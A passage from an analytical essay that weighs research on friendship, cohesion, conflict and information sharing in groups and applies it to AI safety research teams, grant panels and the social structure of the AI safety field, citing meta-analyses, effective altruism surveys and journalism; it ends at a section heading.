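In *Friends With Performance Benefits*, Chung, Lount and colleagues (2018) pooled 26 studies that compared groups of friends with groups of acquaintances, 1,016 groups in all. The groups of friends performed better by 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). For example, if groups of acquaintances produced 100 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 20, groups of friends would average about 106. A randomly chosen group of friends would outperform a randomly chosen group of acquaintances about 59% of the time.

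Friends did better on tasks that called for a lot of output, but not on tasks that called for a single or high-quality output. In *Do Cohesive Groups Matter?*, the psychologist David Buck (2020) calls the first kind "maximizing" tasks, such as listing as many ideas as possible, and the second "optimizing" tasks, such as finding the best solution to a problem.

Robert Lount, who co-wrote the study, suggested why in an interview for *Teams work better with a little help from your friends* (Grabmeier, 2017). People who are not friends may be more willing to disagree constructively and less likely to go along with the crowd. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it, and research on team conflict gives it little support. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* reports that a 2003 meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their work performed worse (a correlation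 of −.23), while a larger one in 2012 found almost no relationship (−.01). Those averages may hide cases where disagreement helped, and teams may argue more because they are failing. Even so, people who are not friends would gain from disagreeing only if they did so constructively.

A simpler explanation is that friendship mostly adds motivation, which helps less when a task depends on skill. Faber takes this view in *Friends With Unexpected Benefits*. She writes that friendship does not help a group on a mathematical puzzle, "but it doesn't hurt it either". She is right to read the result as a lack of benefit, not as evidence of harm, and it counts somewhat against the idea that friends generally decide badly. But the result could also reflect two effects that cancel out, if friends try harder and criticize less.

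The overall estimate is less certain than a single figure suggests. An earlier version of the analysis, *Do Friends Perform Better?* (Chung, 2015), pooled 24 studies of 924 teams and found a d of 0.45. Adding two studies could have lowered the average to 0.31 only if friends had done far worse in both, so the researchers probably also changed which studies they included or how they calculated the effects. In the 2015 version, the advantage of friends also depended on how much members relied on one another to do the task, but in the 2018 version it did not. The difference between quantity and quality appeared in both versions, which is some reason to trust it more.

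The comparison also leaves out colleagues who aren't friends, the group that matters most for a professional field. Faber describes the acquaintances in these studies as people with no meaningful shared past, no close knowledge of each other and fairly neutral feelings. Colleagues who have worked together for three years without socializing are neither friends nor acquaintances in this sense. They may know each other's strengths as well as friends do, and Chung and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect friends to outperform them.

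### Why friends might gain from size when decisions suffer

In Chung and colleagues' data, the advantage of working with friends grew with group size. But the 1994 groupthink meta-analysis found that cohesion harmed decisions more in larger groups.

Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when others share the work, could explain why group size and type of task both matter. Loafing gets worse as groups grow, because it becomes harder to see who contributed what. Buck points out that cohesion can reduce loafing, so friends' advantage over acquaintances should grow with group size. Extra effort helps less with a decision. Once someone on a grant panel has spotted the flaw in an application, the panel gains little from an eighth member's work, but if that member is a friend, the person who spotted the flaw has one more person they may not want to contradict. If so, larger groups of friends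 should do better on tasks that reward quantity but not on tasks that reward a correct answer. Nobody has shown that combination yet, since Chung and colleagues reported group size and type of task as separate patterns.

Seunghoo Chung gave Grabmeier a different explanation, that friends can divide the work better because they know each other's strengths and weaknesses. Larger groups have more work to divide. If so, friends should have their biggest advantage when members depend on one another, but the 2018 analysis found no such difference. Faber adds that the advantage also held when people worked fairly independently, for instance when each member of a team tried to sell as much as possible.

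Mullen and Copper's results are consistent with this. The link between cohesion and performance was about as strong in groups that had to work closely together (.253) as in groups that added up individual scores (.221). But Buck cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Stanley Gully and colleagues that found a stronger link when members had to go back and forth with one another. That analysis examined cohesion in general, not friendship, so it leaves open whether the explanation holds for friends.

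The contradiction may also be partly a coincidence, because the groups were small. Chung and colleagues' studies had 3,467 participants in total, according to Grabmeier, or an average of 3.4 per group. In the experiments that Mullen and Copper pooled, every group had three, four or five members, and only one test used groups of five. A "larger group" in this literature can therefore mean four students instead of three. If the experiments with groups of four also happened to use different tasks, the tasks could explain the apparent effect of size.

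Mullen and Copper also found that the link between cohesion and performance weakened as groups grew. They suggest that large groups tend to be low on both, so the two vary too little to correlate strongly. This needn't conflict with Chung and colleagues' findings, because a researcher who fills a large group with friends makes it unusually cohesive.

Loafing is the most plausible of these explanations, mainly because it explains why friends do better on independent work. None of them justifies a prediction about a research organization with fifty staff.

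### Experiments, agendas and sound results

Research involves both kinds of task. Applying Chung and colleagues' distinction to research extrapolates from jobs such as brainstorming and moving heavy objects, and no study cited here tested the distinction on AI safety researchers.

Running many experiments is the closest match to a maximizing task. Suppose a team has a month to test a method for detecting deception in AI models on 200 variations of a prompt. Much of the work is repetitive, and someone has to restart runs that fail overnight. Friends may well get through more of it than acquaintances because they encourage each other to keep working.

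Choosing a research agenda is closer to an optimizing task. A team may list thirty possible directions, and friends may list more, but the team can pursue only one or two. The result depends on whether it picks a good one, and friends had no advantage on that kind of task. A wrong choice also wastes more effort if the team then works hard on it for two years.

When checking whether a result is sound, friends may reread the code and repeat the experiment more often, since both take persistence. But deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion takes skill and a willingness to say no, and the studies give no reason to prefer friends for that task.

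Greater output can even increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a team tests ideas that don't work, and one test in twenty looks successful by chance. Forty tests will produce about two false successes. If friendship helps the team run sixty, they will produce about three, unless the team also starts to demand stronger evidence. A funder who counts papers would see that friendship had increased output but could easily miss the additional false success.

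This two-way division of tasks is crude. Knowledge at Wharton reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. Whether groups did better than individuals depended heavily on the task. Some research jobs that look like optimizing may reward persistence. A proof, for example, is a single output with a strict standard of quality, but a team may find it only after a hundred failed approaches.

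## How could friendship or shared work distort a group's judgment?

Friendship can keep people from saying what they think, and it can also lead them to think alike. Shared work can have both effects even among people who don't particularly like one another. The two effects are worth distinguishing because people who think alike can argue freely and still make the same large mistake.

### How a private doubt becomes a false consensus

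Suppose a member of a grant panel notices that an application includes nothing to compare its results with, but a close friend of hers on the panel has been praising it. Speaking up would slightly improve the panel's chance of a good decision. It might also make her next dinner with the friend awkward, or embarrass her if she has misread the application, so she says nothing. The others take her silence for agreement, the next doubter becomes less willing to speak, and the panel funds the application unanimously although three of its five members had doubts.

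Evidence from company boards supports the idea that people weigh the social risks of disagreeing. Malenko, an economist who studies boards, cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. One of their main reasons was that they didn't want to look incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. In another case, a director who had approved a controversial loan explained that "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". However, people can respect colleagues who aren't their friends, and a panelist may fear looking foolish in front of strangers even more than in front of friends.

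Keeping quiet about a disagreement can also affect what people do next. Grabmeier describes a study in which people who felt they were in the minority avoided explaining their position to someone with the majority view, then behaved in ways that did not match their own opinions. On a grant panel, the equivalent would be someone who doubts a proposal but votes to fund it.

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately doubt a plan but each believes the others support it. Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of PEERS, a group that campaigned in the 1990s to legalize needle exchange in Denver. One outspoken board member urged the group to run an exchange illegally. Vice president Mary Seawell and the seven other members were uncomfortable with the idea but sat through months of meetings about it without objecting. When Seawell finally spoke,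 several others quickly agreed with her. The quarrel that followed started the group's collapse.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They surveyed outside directors, whose role is to assess strategy independently, at more than 200 medium-sized US companies. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns. They were then less likely to raise them, and the board was less likely to change its strategy.

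However, people sometimes read silence as agreement with their own view rather than the speaker's. In three experiments in *The Sounds of Silence* (2019), observers of a conversation mostly assumed that its silent members shared the observers' views, even when most of the speakers took the opposite side. If that holds on a grant panel, the friend praising the application will take silence as support, but another doubter should take it as doubt and find it easier to speak. Westphal and Bednar's directors are a closer match to grant panelists than these observers are, since the directors were judging real decisions among colleagues they would meet again.

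### How trust makes criticism cheaper

Westphal and Bednar also found that pluralistic ignorance was most likely on boards where directors had few friendships and came from different backgrounds, which suggests that friendship is not the main cause of silence. A likely explanation for this finding is that friends learn each other's real opinions outside meetings. A panelist who knows that her friend is unhappy with an application doesn't have to guess what his silence means, and he is less likely to take her criticism as an attack. Benoît Monin, a psychologist who commented on the study for Stanford Social Innovation Review, pointed out that people usually blame silence on cohesion. He and the researchers concluded that social ties can make people more or less likely to voice doubts, but nobody had yet identified when each happens.

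A laboratory experiment also gives some support to the idea that trust helps. *Interpersonal relationships and task performance* (Jehn and Shah, 1997) compared friends with acquaintances in 53 groups of three, on a decision-making task and a motor task. The friends performed significantly better on both, although later pooled research found that friends' advantage was mainly in output.

Trust among judges is less reassuring when they are also friends with the person they are judging. *It pays to have friends* classified 87% of company boards as independent by the usual test, which looks for financial and family ties to the chief executive, but only 62% when the test also included social ties. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, and tied pay and turnover more closely to company performance, than boards that passed only the usual test. Other differences between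 the boards may explain part of this. Even so, a panel of friends that is frank about a stranger's application could easily be lenient about a mutual friend's.

### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Even people who speak freely may spend their time discussing what they all already know. Suppose five panelists all know the same three strengths of application A. Application B has five strengths, but each panelist has noticed a different one. Each panelist therefore sees three strengths in A and one in B, though they would count five for B if they pooled what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Discussion tends to favor A because any panelist can bring up its strengths, while each strength of B comes up only if the one person who noticed it mentions it.

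*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. In hidden-profile tasks, groups spent far more time on information everyone already had than on information only one member held (a correlation of .69). The tendency was stronger when the task had no provably right answer (.86) than when it had one (.62), though the higher figure comes from only four samples. Choosing grants usually has no provably right answer.

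Groups performed better when members shared more of the information that only one of them had (correlation .50). Performance was less strongly linked to openness, meaning how broadly members exchanged information of any kind (.32). More cohesive groups were more open (.31) but shared only slightly more unique information (.11). Mesmer-Magnus told Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, that teams who talk more among themselves "aren't necessarily sharing useful information". A panel of friends may therefore talk a lot without anyone mentioning a decisive fact that only one of them knows.

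Friendship does not explain the whole problem, since many of these experiments used groups that had formed only for the study. Differences between members can also make it worse. Members who resembled one another shared somewhat more information (.22), including information that only one of them held (.27). Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that teams share least when sharing would help them most. Similar people share information more easily, but they probably know less that is new to each other.

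### Is more disagreement better?

Groups that disagree more do slightly worse on average, though one might expect them to do better if unspoken doubts were the main reason groups decide badly. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* pooled 268 samples of teams and found that team performance had a correlation of −.09 with task conflict (disagreement about the work) and −.28 with relationship conflict (personal friction).

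If 200 teams were split in half by relationship conflict and again by performance, a correlation of −.28 would put about 41 of the 100 teams with more conflict in the better-performing half, compared with 59 of the other 100, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. For task conflict, the split would be roughly 47 to 53. The gaps would be wider if the correlations had been calculated from the halves themselves, as in the earlier example of 200 grant panels. These results count against encouraging argument for its own sake, and give some reason to value friendship if people who like one another have fewer personal quarrels.

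The correlation for task conflict varies widely around its average, though. The analysis estimates that the true correlation lies between −.48 and .30 in four out of five settings. It was about −.34 for teams doing production and service work, where arguments interrupt a routine, but only about −.05 for teams making decisions. De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 meta-analysis, *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, had found the opposite, that conflict did more harm in complex tasks such as decision-making. The newer analysis has far more data, so it deserves more weight.

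Only eight samples measured decision quality itself. Teams with more task conflict made better decisions in those samples (a correlation of .19), but the range of uncertainty runs from −.29 to .67, so the true correlation could be negative, zero or positive. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The correlation between task conflict and performance was about −.26 when teams rated themselves and −.08 when someone else rated them, which may be because people who think their team is failing remember more arguments.

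Task conflict also did more harm in samples where it was more strongly correlated with relationship conflict. When that correlation was .2, task conflict had almost no link with performance, but when it was .6, the estimated link was about −.17. Members who are already on bad terms may take a technical objection as a personal attack. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time.

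These figures don't directly show whether the panelist should mention the missing comparison, because they come from team members' reports of how much conflict they had experienced. If she raised the problem and everyone agreed within five minutes, the panel might report hardly any conflict, while a panel that argued all afternoon about the wording of a rejection letter would report plenty.

Friends may also benefit less from arguing than other colleagues do. *Conflicts with Friends* (2017) followed 120 teams through a four-month business simulation. Task conflict between non-friends was associated with better performance, but task conflict between friends had no association with performance. Relationship conflict was associated with worse performance when it was between friends and better performance when it was between non-friends. That last result fits the pooled evidence so poorly that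 the others need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### How commitment to the work can mislead

Shared work can distort a team's judgment even when its members aren't friends. Suppose five researchers have spent 18 months building a test that is meant to detect deception in AI models. A new colleague finds that it mostly detects short answers. The team calls this a bug and adds an exception. They ask her to repeat her result on three more models, although they never required this for results they liked. They can't recover the 18 months, so the time spent should not affect their decision. But dropping the test would mean admitting that the time was wasted, and perhaps withdrawing a paper.

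Whether commitment helps depends on what people are committed to. Researchers who mainly want to know whether models deceive would be grateful to the new colleague, while those who mainly want their test to succeed would not. Both groups might still score high on a questionnaire about task cohesion.

Researchers may plausibly defend methods because they have invested in them, but there is less direct evidence for this than for group members staying silent. Westphal and Bednar studied boards that persisted with failing strategies, but attributed this to directors misjudging one another's views, not to attachment to past effort. The escalation experiment by Thompson, Kray and colleagues compared friends with non-friends, not with teams committed to a project. These studies don't show how often researchers defend methods for this reason or whether doing so harms judgment more than friendship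 does.

### What happens when reviewers make the same mistakes

Even if nobody stays silent or gets defensive, a panel loses much of its value when its members tend to be wrong about the same applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when groups reach correct decisions. The optimistic ones show that in suitable conditions a majority vote does better than one person's judgment.

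If five reviewers each judge an application correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will be right 83.7% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that all five are right (16.8%), exactly four are (36.0%) and exactly three are (30.9%). The table shows what happens when each reviewer is still right 70% of the time but their judgments are no longer independent.

| How the five reviewers vote | How often the majority is right |
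|---|---|
| All independently | 83.7% |
| Two always vote together | 78.4% |
| Three vote together on half the applications | 76.8% |
| Three always vote together | 70.0% |

If three people on a five-person review panel always vote together, the other two votes can't change the result, and the panel is right exactly as often as the three are. Suppose each reviewer alone is right 70% of the time. A majority of five independent votes would then be right 83.7% of the time. If the three took a private vote among themselves and all backed the winner, they would be right 78.4% of the time. If they are friends who talk over each application beforehand, their discussion may make them more accurate, for example because one catches another's mistake, but their shared verdict would have to be right more than 83.7% of the time to beat five independent votes.

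A shared method can do similar damage even among strangers. Suppose all five reviewers rely on the same benchmark, a standard test of AI models, and that it is misleading for one application in five. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time when the benchmark is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which is still 70% overall (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). The majority is right 94.2% of the time when the benchmark is sound but only 16.3% of the time when it is misleading, or 78.6% overall.

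Adding more reviewers would not solve this. A large enough panel of independent reviewers would almost always be right, but even a thousand reviewers using the shared benchmark would be right only about 80% of the time, because nearly all of them would be wrong together in the remaining cases. Dietrich and List make the general point in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the classical result assumes independence, which many expert panels lack. Five friends who use different methods could therefore be a better panel than five strangers who trained in the same laboratory.

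### Cremer's argument about value-alignment

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent several years around effective altruism, argued that the movement was unintentionally selecting for similarity. She criticized its preference for "value-aligned" people, a term that here refers to colleagues, not AI systems.

Cremer argues that someone who wants to do as much good as possible with each dollar will prefer colleagues who already agree on the basics, because debating the basics again takes time. But she could find no clear public definition of value-alignment. She thought that in practice people counted as aligned once they had adopted enough of the movement's norms, including its methods, priorities, diet and donation habits. People also tend to like those who resemble them, and teams get along better when members like one another. An employer who tries to hire for shared values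 may therefore end up hiring for similarity and liking. A later critique, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, similarly argues that the phrase usually means commitment to a particular package of views.

According to Cremer, the movement's structure reinforced the effect. People moved between the central organizations, and some received grants and later awarded them. Members admired intelligence so much that someone who rejected a leader's reasoning risked seeming not to understand it. Small disagreements were welcome and reassured everyone that criticism was working. People with deeper objections tended to leave or never join, so the movement lost the critics most likely to notice a fundamental mistake.

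Cremer relied mainly on her own experience and said that better data were needed. Some members told her they kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding, and there are also reports of self-censorship in Berkeley's AI safety circles. She also cited a 2019 survey in which 81% of effective altruists leaned toward consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes, and another survey in which 23% of philosophers did. But a movement devoted to improving outcomes would attract consequentialists even if nobody selected for them. Cremer accepted that too much variety can also make a group dysfunctional.

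Her argument is more convincing about people thinking alike than about people keeping quiet. Westphal and Bednar found less pluralistic ignorance among directors with similar backgrounds, and Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that similar members share more information. But people with the same philosophy and reading list, like the five reviewers with one benchmark, can't raise an objection that none of them has thought of, however open their discussion. The bond may also be group identification rather than friendship, since hiring for shared values could strengthen it, and Hogg and Hains linked it to groupthink symptoms.

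### From small groups to a whole field

A few bad panels need not harm a whole field. Suppose three funders consider a sound but unusual project, and each wrongly rejects 30% of such projects. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject it only 2.7% of the time. If the same people sit on all three funders' panels, or the funders all ask the same trusted adviser, the figure could be as high as 30%. Small-group effects become a problem for the field when a few panels, workplaces and hiring teams make most of the important decisions and share enough members to repeat the same mistakes.

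Hiring can increase the overlap. According to Emerald Publishing's summary of their study, Westphal and Stern followed company directors for two years to see who gained seats on other boards where a fellow director was chief executive or helped choose new members. Women and members of ethnic minorities were substantially less likely to gain such a seat. The researchers controlled for friendship, so having fewer friends on the board does not seem to explain the whole difference.

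A small bias can add up if it recurs in every round of selection. Suppose half the newcomers to a field hold an unpopular view about which research matters. They go through five rounds, such as a fellowship, a first job, a grant, a renewal and a seat on a panel, and are 10% less likely than the other newcomers to get through each one. After five rounds, they make up about 37% of those who remain. If some rounds favored them instead, much of the difference would disappear.

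A field can also correct such mistakes if people whom one circle rejects can work elsewhere. A researcher who fails to get a grant may still do the research at a university or company and publish it. That protection is weaker if those employers ask the same circle for references.

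## How strong are friendship ties among AI safety researchers?

Friendship ties seem to be strong among people who work in or near a few shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and weak or absent for many others. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI safety researchers have close friends, housemates or partners in the field. The evidence is indirect and comes from surveys of effective altruists, a study of the field's culture, co-authorship data, and descriptions by people who know the field well.

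### From blogs to shared offices

AI safety was a social scene before it was much of a profession. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to work on AI safety, in 2000. Many prominent researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 Transformer article. Readers of LessWrong argued about AI online and organized local meetups, and some shared houses. Effective altruists started their own local groups and conferences.

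Indifference from outside the field probably pushed AI safety researchers closer together. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers whose colleagues reacted like that had good reason to seek out the few people who didn't. The field worked almost alone for nearly a decade, so its tight social network is not very surprising.

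Personal trust still matters online. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must gain "significant trust" from existing members, and working on AI alignment for a living is not enough. However, members can trust a person's work without being their friend.

Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London came later. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours describes them in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* as places that help people make connections and find opportunities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed that personal connections and direct encouragement, often from workshops and other in-person events, played a part in people's stories of how they entered the field.

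In early AI safety, two people could easily become friends through a forum or a meetup years before they worked for the same employer. In most jobs, people become colleagues first and sometimes friends later.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field's culture

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens by describing how this community shapes most of an imagined computer science student's major decisions. She joins a campus group, reads its books, finds its web forums and ends up building language models at a tech company.

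Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where the researchers worked, lists the four "sites" they analyzed:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began its work in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and also looked at the job listings of 80,000 Hours. In another interview, for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had kept meeting people with these interests at AI events. She described them as "tightly clustered" but outside the mainstream, and wanted to know how a sudden influx of money would affect them.

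The study started from a list of grants from a fund with close ties to effective altruism, which will lead to people with similar ties. It can therefore describe how this community sustains itself, but not what share of AI safety researchers belong to it. The team also did not count friendships. Ahmed is a critic of the field, and her paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI. One of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work, so they were a fairly close-knit group too, though that doesn't make the paper's descriptions wrong.

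Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas, or didn't call themselves effective altruists, but liked the community. For them, the attraction was social. She thinks many people are looking for somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma. But liking the community may mean liking its members as a group, which Hogg and Hains distinguished from friendship with particular people.

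Ahmed also found people with hardly any social tie to the field, such as computer science professors who treated Future Fund money like any other grant. They used it to get a semester free from teaching and did AI safety research, at least for a while.

### What effective altruists report about their connections

The best numbers come from the EA Survey, a recurring survey of effective altruists. In 2019, 1,580 respondents answered a question about how many effective altruists they knew "well enough to (hypothetically) ask for a personal favor". Their answers were as follows.

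| Effective altruists known well enough to ask for a favor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 1–2 | 25% |
| 3–6 | 25% |
| 7–10 | 6% |
| More than 10 | 18% |

The most common answer was "none", but answers varied widely with how engaged people said they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. At the highest level, 60.7% knew more than ten people well enough, compared with 13.7% at the next level down and less than 2% at every lower level.

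Effective altruists as a whole were probably even less connected than the table suggests, because people with few connections were less likely to be in the sample. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimates that there were about 6,500 active effective altruists, about 2,300 of them highly engaged, and that the survey reached some 40% of the highly engaged and a smaller share of the rest.

The 60.7% is also weaker evidence of friendship than it looks, because the question doesn't separate friends from colleagues. The highest level of engagement includes people who work for organizations aligned with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found that about 10% of respondents worked at an effective altruist organization at the time and 13% had done so before. Someone with fifteen colleagues could truthfully answer "more than 10" without being close friends with any of them, since people often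 ask colleagues for favors.

In response to another question from 2019, nearly 30% of those who answered said that having no close friends in effective altruism was a barrier to getting more involved. The share without close friends there could be much higher, because people who didn't want to get more involved had no reason to tick that box. In response to a separate question, 44% said they would like to socialize more with other effective altruists.

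Later surveys covered influence rather than closeness. Respondents picked the factors that had most improved their ability to have an impact over the previous year, and personal contact with other effective altruists came first in both 2022 (40.9%) and 2024 (42.3%). The small rise means little because respondents could pick only three factors in 2022 but any number in 2024. In 2024, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents chose personal contact, compared with 17.9% of the less engaged, a large gap like the one on the favor question. These answers may not reflect friendship, since a useful contact may be a mentor or former manager whom the respondent doesn't particularly like.

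The 2024 survey also suggests that the gap persists because people meet new contacts through those they already have. Among highly engaged respondents, 41.4% had made a valuable new connection in the past year through someone they already knew, compared with 16.6% of the less engaged. Of the less engaged, 54.5% had made no valuable new connection through any of the sources listed, compared with 12.6% of the highly engaged.

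All these figures describe effective altruists, many of whom work on global poverty or animal welfare, or in ordinary jobs. They leave out AI safety researchers who have no connection to effective altruism. The surveys' closest evidence on AI safety is a 2022 comparison in which people who prioritized the long-term future, a group that tends to worry about AI, named personal contact more often than people who prioritized nearer-term causes. The first group was also more engaged in general, so its interest in AI may explain little of the difference.

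### Work, home and weekends in the Bay Area

Transformer's article makes the boldest published claim about personal ties. Its writer doubts that you could easily find a Bay Area AI safety researcher without "close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in the same office or at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). Taken literally, this claim is weak because anyone who works in an office has coworkers there. The writer also claims, more specifically, that researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles sometimes live with, date and spend their time online only with each other. The article gives no count, so "sometimes" could mean a dozen people or several hundred.

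Transformer mentions one marriage, between the researcher Paul Christiano and a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety previously known as Open Philanthropy. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at a US government AI center. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from both Coefficient Giving and the frontier labs. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so the publication is part of the network it describes. The marriage is good evidence that personal ties between researchers and funders exist near the center of the field, but one couple can't show how common they are.

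In August 2026, a participant in a summer residency at Constellation, where people from many of the main AI safety organizations work, described how easy it is in the Bay Area to work with AI safety people, eat lunch with them, live with them, attend an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the field. The participant also described a colleague who was bothered to realize how much he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of the people around him. Someone else could tell from these mannerisms who had influenced him.

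The participant liked much of this life. Having people nearby who understand the work makes collaboration easier and an unusual career less lonely. But sharing a building and a subject evidently doesn't guarantee friendship or a well-functioning team. Some residents felt isolated, and several were surprised by unclear expectations and poor follow-through from senior people they worked with closely.

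The account's author sensibly cautioned that some of the patterns were speculative, that both the residency and Constellation are unusually intense, and that other high-pressure fields might look much the same. For the fall of 2026, the author planned to interview AI safety workers about their relationships and, where possible, to talk to their relatives, partners, old friends and former colleagues. Those interviews could supply some of the missing direct evidence, although a few dozen won't show how widespread any pattern is.

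### A dense core and a loosely tied periphery

The low numbers in the surveys and the vivid descriptions of Berkeley can both be right if a small core of people in the field know one another well and a much larger group at its edges know hardly anyone.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. The 100 people in its core each have 30 friends within the core. The other 900 each have two friends in the field, both in the core. About 30% of the possible friendships within the core then exist (1,500 out of 4,950). Across the whole field, the figure is less than 1% (3,300 out of 499,500).

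People would see the field very differently depending on their place in it. A core member has 48 friends on average, 30 of them in the core, even though the core makes up only a tenth of the field. She might reasonably conclude that everyone knows everyone. One of the EA Survey's researchers has noticed something like this among effective altruists. Those he talks to are mostly well connected, and they are usually surprised by how few connections other people report.

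Outside observers can make the same mistake. A journalist who starts with a core member and asks each new contact to introduce another will mostly meet people in the core. In this example, even a journalist who starts in the periphery reaches the core at the first introduction. Articles about the field's social life are therefore likely to describe the core, and readers may take it for the whole field.

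The nearest thing to network data concerns joint papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics here means research on problems such as bias and accountability in existing systems. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists.

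Part of this result comes from the method, so it is weaker evidence of a closed circle than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers. When two people write a paper purely about safety, that paper pushes both of them toward the "safety" label, so they are likely to count as a pair of safety specialists whoever else they write with. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly reshuffling the labels, but that doesn't remove this problem.

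Their sample also differs from the people in Transformer's article. It leaves out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community publishes. It probably includes many specialists in technical topics such as robustness who have never been to a rationalist meetup. Joint papers are a sign of shared work, so co-authors who have only met on video calls show up as connected, but housemates who have never published together don't.

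Of the 20,690 authors in the same data, only 4,564, or 22%, had written more than one of the papers. This suggests that much of the published work on these subjects comes from people on the periphery who contribute only briefly, though some of them will be newcomers who go on to write more, and others may publish mainly elsewhere.

Location also separates the core from the periphery. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities. Two of those cities, Berkeley and San Francisco, are 13 miles apart. People in other cities can read the same forums but can't join them for lunch. The case for including London in the core rests mainly on the number of researchers there and on LISA, since the accounts of shared houses and weekends come from the Bay Area. The published results on connections don't compare cities, so any estimate of researchers'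 isolation elsewhere is mostly guesswork.

The number of people with loose ties to the AI safety community may be growing faster than its close-knit core. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 30% of the newest effective altruists named personal contact as a major influence, compared with about 40% of those who had joined much earlier. Newcomers more often credited the 80,000 Hours website and online courses. They have also had less time to make friends, so the difference may be a stage that every generation goes through. But as AI safety organizations hire and train more people, a smaller share of the field can belong to any one group of friends.

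### Is this different from academia?

Academics also befriend and marry one another. Transformer points out that academic couples struggle to find jobs at the same university so often that the difficulty has a name, the "two-body problem". Without figures for either group, nobody can say whether AI safety researchers are more likely than, say, astronomers to marry a colleague, and a few well-known couples are not evidence that they are.

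AI safety more plausibly differs from academia in who else belongs to the circle. An academic's spouse may work in the same department, but the people who judge their grant applications usually work at other institutions. In AI safety, funders may share a building and a group of friends with the researchers they fund, and employees of frontier labs may do the same with the people who test those labs' models. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these situations in good faith, but the writer is concerned that the situations at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

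Some core members may also need outsiders less. In 2023, Krueger listed reasons AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A specialist in a small branch of mathematics might say the same, but would normally still submit the paper to a journal, where outsiders might read it.

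Checks by outsiders seem to be rare in AI safety, though the evidence is thin. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not apply the same test to ordinary machine learning papers, which might have done just as badly.

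A fair comparison would require asking the EA Survey's favor question of both AI safety researchers and members of a small academic field with one or two main centers, with separate answers for friends, housemates, partners and colleagues. Without that survey I can only guess, but people in the Berkeley core are probably more closely tied to each other than people in most academic fields, because their homes, offices and funders overlap. There is little reason to expect unusually close ties among researchers elsewhere.

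## Is shared research work becoming the main bond in AI safety?

Shared research work is probably becoming the main bond in company safety teams and government institutes, but probably not in local communities. In small nonprofits, friendship and shared work are so mixed that ranking them is close to guessing. These judgments are based on how people enter the field and how employers organize work, because nobody appears to have published a study that measures both bonds in AI safety teams.

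The field looks more like a profession than it did when it existed mostly on blogs. AI companies have safety departments, Britain and the European Union have government bodies working on AI safety, and mentored programs train newcomers by giving them research to do.

### How many people work on AI safety?

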